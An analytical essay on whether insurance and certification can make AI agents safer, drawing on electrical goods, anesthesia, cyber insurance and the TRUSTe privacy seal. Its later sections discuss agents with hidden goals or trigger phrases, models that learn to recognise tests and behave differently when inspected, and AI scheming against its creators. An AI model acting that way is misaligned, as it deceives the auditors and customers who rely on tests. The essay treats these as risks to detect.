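Few losses from AI agents have been recorded, so older technologies are a better guide to whether insurers and certifiers improve safety. Electrical goods and anesthesia became much safer while insurers were closely involved. Cyber insurance grew for two decades, but its critics argue that it did little for security. Websites that displayed a well-known privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

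### Insurers as private regulators

In a 2012 article, the legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can regulate some risky behavior better than governments can. The Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation* condenses that article. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution and requires its customers to take it can win business by offering a lower premium. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also gains from every covered loss that doesn't happen.

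A premium discount lets each policyholder decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a stricter refund limit would save the insurer $20,000 a year, and the insurer takes that amount off the premium. A retailer that can add the limit for $5,000 will do so, but one that would lose $30,000 of business from annoyed customers will not. A government rule would normally treat both retailers the same way.

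Insurers can also pay for precautions that help other people. LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars, deters car theft in general, so the owner who buys one gets only part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of it, and insurers often give LoJack owners a 20% discount. Similarly, an insurer with thousands of policyholders using the same language model would gain more from an audit of that model than any one of them would. Pricing is one of seven ways liability insurers regulate their customers, according to Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, and the others include contract terms, claims handling and research.

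The main objection is that insurance can make customers less careful (moral hazard), and an insurer has to offset this effect before it makes anything safer. A retailer that loses $100,000 a year without insurance might buy a policy, stop checking refunds and lose $150,000. If the insurer then requires some checks and losses fall to $120,000, it can truthfully report that its checks prevented $30,000 of losses, but the retailer still loses $20,000 more than it did without insurance.

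Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that this can happen but finds that insurers often reduce harm when their customers otherwise have too little reason to be careful. A retailer that pays for its own wrong refunds already has a good reason to prevent them, but a model provider has less reason if its contracts cap damages at a year's fees. Insuring the provider's liability would do little to correct this, because the insurer would owe no more than the capped amount either.

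Insurers may not want a safer market. In the premium formula from Trout and colleagues, profit is a fixed share of the premium, so the insurer earned $45,000 a year on the refund agent. If every agent became half as risky, the profit per customer would fall to $22,500. *The Dark Side of Insurance* warns that insurers as a group can gain from higher risk for this reason, and that the ransoms cyber insurers pay help fund further attacks. Competition counters the incentive to prefer higher risk, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can take customers from its rivals.

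### Electrical goods and anesthesia

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because electrical equipment had created a new kind of fire hazard. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required its mark, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it. Building codes later required certified products for some uses.

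Trout and colleagues give the recent example of arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. UL investigated the devices in 1995 and published a standard for them in 1996, and the US electrical code required them in 1999. Government engineers estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

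Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway as owners replaced old wiring. The drop is also weak evidence about insurance, because insurers founded UL but no longer fund it, and builders installed the devices because the electrical code required them, not to get an insurance discount. The example is better evidence for independent testing backed by a legal requirement.

Insurers played a more direct part in anesthesia safety. Malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, and insurers joined the American Society of Anesthesiologists in the closed claims project. The project pools confidential records of claims, looks for common causes of injury and recommends safer practices. Anesthesiologists who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance.

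Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums also fell substantially, although the average payment on a paid claim rose.

Trout and colleagues report that experts widely consider the project, along with mutual insurers, a major cause of the improvement. It is still hard to say how much the project contributed, because no comparable group of hospitals went without its advice, and monitoring equipment and training improved over the same decades. The discounts may also have gone partly to doctors who were already careful. Even if the project caused only a third of the improvement, its review of old claims would have saved 30 lives per million patients.

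Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, offers somewhat better evidence about premiums. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its own injury record, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite direct evidence that this improved safety, especially at larger firms. One likely reason is that a large firm has enough injuries for its record to reflect how careful it is, while a small firm can go years without an injury by luck. A retailer with one AI agent and a small chance of a large loss could likewise avoid a loss for years by luck.

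### Schwarcz and Wolff on cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for agent insurance, because it also covers software whose faults are hard to see. It grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue, so companies wanted insurance for the legal costs.

By October 2012, US officials hoped that the cyber insurance market could do some of the government's work in improving security, and the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them, and update their requirements every year. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers did almost none of this. They learned to cover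 losses from attacks and limit their customers' liability, but did little to strengthen their customers' security.

Cyber insurers lacked good data from the start. Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal information, and those that kept quiet avoided lawsuits and embarrassment. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did little to predict future ones. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

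Insurers also could not easily tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which miss important details. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would catch this, but it costs money, and brokers and customers prefer insurers that ask for less. Most insurers therefore set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid much the same premium as before.

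Even insurers willing to inspect their customers did not know which safeguards to demand. They could not easily learn this from their own claims files, which often did not record what safeguards a company had when it was attacked. The lawyers insurers send to oversee an investigation sometimes prefer not to have this in writing, because people suing the company could use it. Similarly, a cautious lawyer might advise the retailer not to replay an agent's incident several hundred times, because doing so might reveal that the model has a hidden goal.

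Cyber insurers also have less at stake than the theory assumes. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, and that cyber insurers pass half of their premiums on to reinsurers. If reinsurers also pay half of the claims, a precaution that prevents a typical $100,000 loss saves the insurer only about $14,000. Few insurers would pay $20,000 for an inspection that prevents such a loss, although the customer, insurer and reinsurer together would gain $80,000.

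Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to be no better. Companies rarely have to report AI failures, models change quickly, and few insurers employ people who can assess them. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, so no single team of underwriters sees enough of them to become expert. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to study. They also accept that narrow performance guarantees, like Munich Re's, can work, but say these do not address the risks that most concern AI safety advocates.

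They would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests now. In cybersecurity, the US did not pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, 20 years after California's law on personal data. CSIS, which is more hopeful about AI insurance, agrees that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what customers said about themselves.

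The argument about incentives is convincing, but neither article compares attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. Security might have been worse without insurers' demands. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard but offers no evidence. If insurers did this, they did it late. Trout and colleagues, who also think insurers can improve security, believe insurers could have lessened the ransomware surge by enforcing minimum requirements much earlier.

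### What loss ratios can show

Trout and colleagues answer the skeptics with data on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, here including some legal and investigation costs. Among the 20 largest US groups selling cyber insurance, the best-performing quarter of insurers had loss ratios consistently more than 20% below the market's. The gap between them and the worst-performing quarter widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

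A low loss ratio can have several causes, and only one of them makes customers safer. Consider an insurer that collects $1 million in premiums and pays $600,000 in claims:

| What the insurer changes | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Losses from attacks across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $600,000 | 60% | Unchanged |
| Helps customers prevent attacks | $1 million | $400,000 | 40% | Lower |
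| Replaces its riskiest customers with safer ones | $1 million | $400,000 | 40% | Unchanged |
| Raises prices by half | $1.5 million | $600,000 | 40% | Unchanged |
| Excludes a common type of attack | $1 million | $400,000 | 40% | Unchanged |

Insurers that turn away risky customers could improve security indirectly if those customers fixed their problems to get insurance. But the customers could also buy a policy from a less demanding insurer, and the market as a whole would be no safer.

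Luck can also produce a large gap, because the comparison defines the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios. Suppose all 20 groups were equally good, but chance moved their loss ratios up or down with a standard deviation of 22 points. The lowest five would then average about 53 points less than the highest five, which is the gap in 2019. If every group's claims rose by 40% the next year and premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would rise by 40% too, and the gap would become

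53 × 1.4 ≈ 74 points,

which is the gap in 2020. The insurers surely do differ in skill, but these figures cannot show by how much.

Trout and colleagues have two better pieces of evidence. Specialist insurers such as Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, report similarly low loss ratios. That makes luck a less likely explanation, but these insurers may have chosen their customers carefully. A survey of German businesses found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy. Higher premiums can't explain this difference because the survey measured losses directly, but insurers may have accepted mainly companies that were already improving their security. An insurer could find out whether its security service prevents attacks by giving it to a random half of its customers and counting successful attacks in each half.

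In the January 2026 article, Trout concedes that cyber insurance is profitable even though insurers find it hard to price individual customers, because company size, scale of use and industry predict total claims well enough. This weakens the argument from loss ratios, since an insurer can have a healthy loss ratio without rewarding any precaution.

Trout still sees a benefit in crude prices, because a company that does more of a risky activity pays more. This would work even if agents had hidden goals that no test could find, since a charge for each conversation makes every agent more expensive to run. But the charge would have to reflect the total risk, including *q*, the unknown chance that a shared model fails for everyone.

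Trout also points out that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies, and have agreed on some minimum safeguards. Testers can also examine a live AI system cheaply. This helps in finding frequent errors and missing safeguards, such as a server that a company forgot to protect, but an outside scan cannot find a hidden goal in a model.

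### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Certification can be counterproductive. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier of websites' privacy practices in the 2000s, let approved sites display its seal, often on the page where visitors entered their details. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether those sites deserved the seal.

Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites from an internet provider's records and matched them with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered and check for spyware. Edelman then compared sites with and without a seal from TRUSTe or from its stricter competitor BBBOnLine.

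| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site).

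TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason for caution. The result held when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dishonest site has much to gain from looking honest, and TRUSTe made this easy. It relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and the sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 but had not required any member to change anything. TRUSTe's early members were more trustworthy and gave the seal a good reputation, which later members could exploit. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later tested as untrustworthy,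 compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both accounts could be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy, and the certifier turns away 120, including half of the untrustworthy ones. Then 50 of the remaining 880 are untrustworthy, or 5.7%. Screening has lowered the share from 10%, but certified sites can still be less trustworthy than the average site because dishonest sites were more likely to apply.

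The study has other limits. Edelman disclosed in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that he had a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, such as flooding visitors with email. That is a fair defense of TRUSTe's auditing, but it does little to help a visitor who took the seal as a sign of good behavior. Buyers of certified agents could make the same mistake, because AIUC-1 does not require testing for hidden goals.

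BBBOnLine's better result is encouraging but could be due to chance. If its 287 sites had been no better than average, about seven would have been untrustworthy, with a 7% chance of three or fewer. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants in more detail, which led to a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it stopped accepting applicants. Detailed review would be even harder to sustain for agents, since vendors change their products every few months.

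### What carries over to AI agents

| Market | Are failures visible? | Pace of change | Who checks? | Does the checker lose money after a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical goods | Yes | Slow | UL | Its founders did, as fire insurers |
| Anesthesia | Usually | Slow | Insurers and doctors, after a claim | Insurers do |
| Cyber insurance | Often not | Fast, and attackers adapt | Mostly the customer, through a questionnaire | The insurer does, for part of the loss |
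| TRUSTe's seal | Not to visitors | Fast | Mostly the website itself | No |
| AI agents | Some are | Very fast | The vendor, AIUC and auditors | AIUC may, if it also insures the agent |

The successes in electrical goods and anesthesia depended on somebody noticing the harm and on experts who could work out its cause. People would notice many agent failures, such as a deleted database or wrong refunds that appear in a retailer's accounts. Insurers could pool these cases as anesthesiologists did, and Trout and colleagues argue that they could learn faster, because AI companies go from development to experience in use in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. The pool would not include failures that nobody notices, such as a purchasing agent quietly favoring one supplier.

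Lessons about safeguards go out of date sooner when the technology changes quickly. UL and the code writers took four years to turn research on one device into a requirement, and the device still worked the same way afterwards. A safeguard for today's agents may be out of date before an insurer has enough claims to know whether it helped. Independent backups and limits on payments should stay useful longer than most safeguards because they do not depend on how the model works.

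A financial stake helps only if it is large enough and covers the failure in question. TRUSTe had no such stake, and its terms prohibited visitors from relying on its certificates. Cyber insurers bear part of their customers' losses but still rely on questionnaires. AIUC insures some of the agents it certifies, so it has more reason to be careful than TRUSTe did.

Hidden goals could also produce bad certificates even if no vendor lied. Suppose a certifier requires 3,000 test conversations without an error, and equal numbers of vendors submit the refund agent that errs at random and the one with a trigger phrase. Only 5% of the agents that err at random would pass, so about 20 agents with the hidden goal would be certified for every one that errs at random.

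A badly wired lamp overheats in UL's laboratory as it would in a bedroom, because testing doesn't change how an electrical fault behaves. Some of the hazards in the online markets, however, could behave differently under inspection. Malicious software can check whether it is running on a virtual computer, like the ones SiteAdvisor used, and stay inactive if it is. A website can also show an inspector different pages from those its visitors see. People had to design those tricks, but a model can learn during training to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Trout argues that AI should involve fewer adversaries than cybersecurity does, but he makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their creators.

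SiteAdvisor's approach is the most useful precedent for testing such a system, because its software signed up as an ordinary visitor without warning the website. A retailer could similarly have testers place real orders and then request refunds that its rules don't allow. The agent would be less likely to detect the test if the orders, payments and customer accounts were real, but the testers would still have to come across the trigger phrase.
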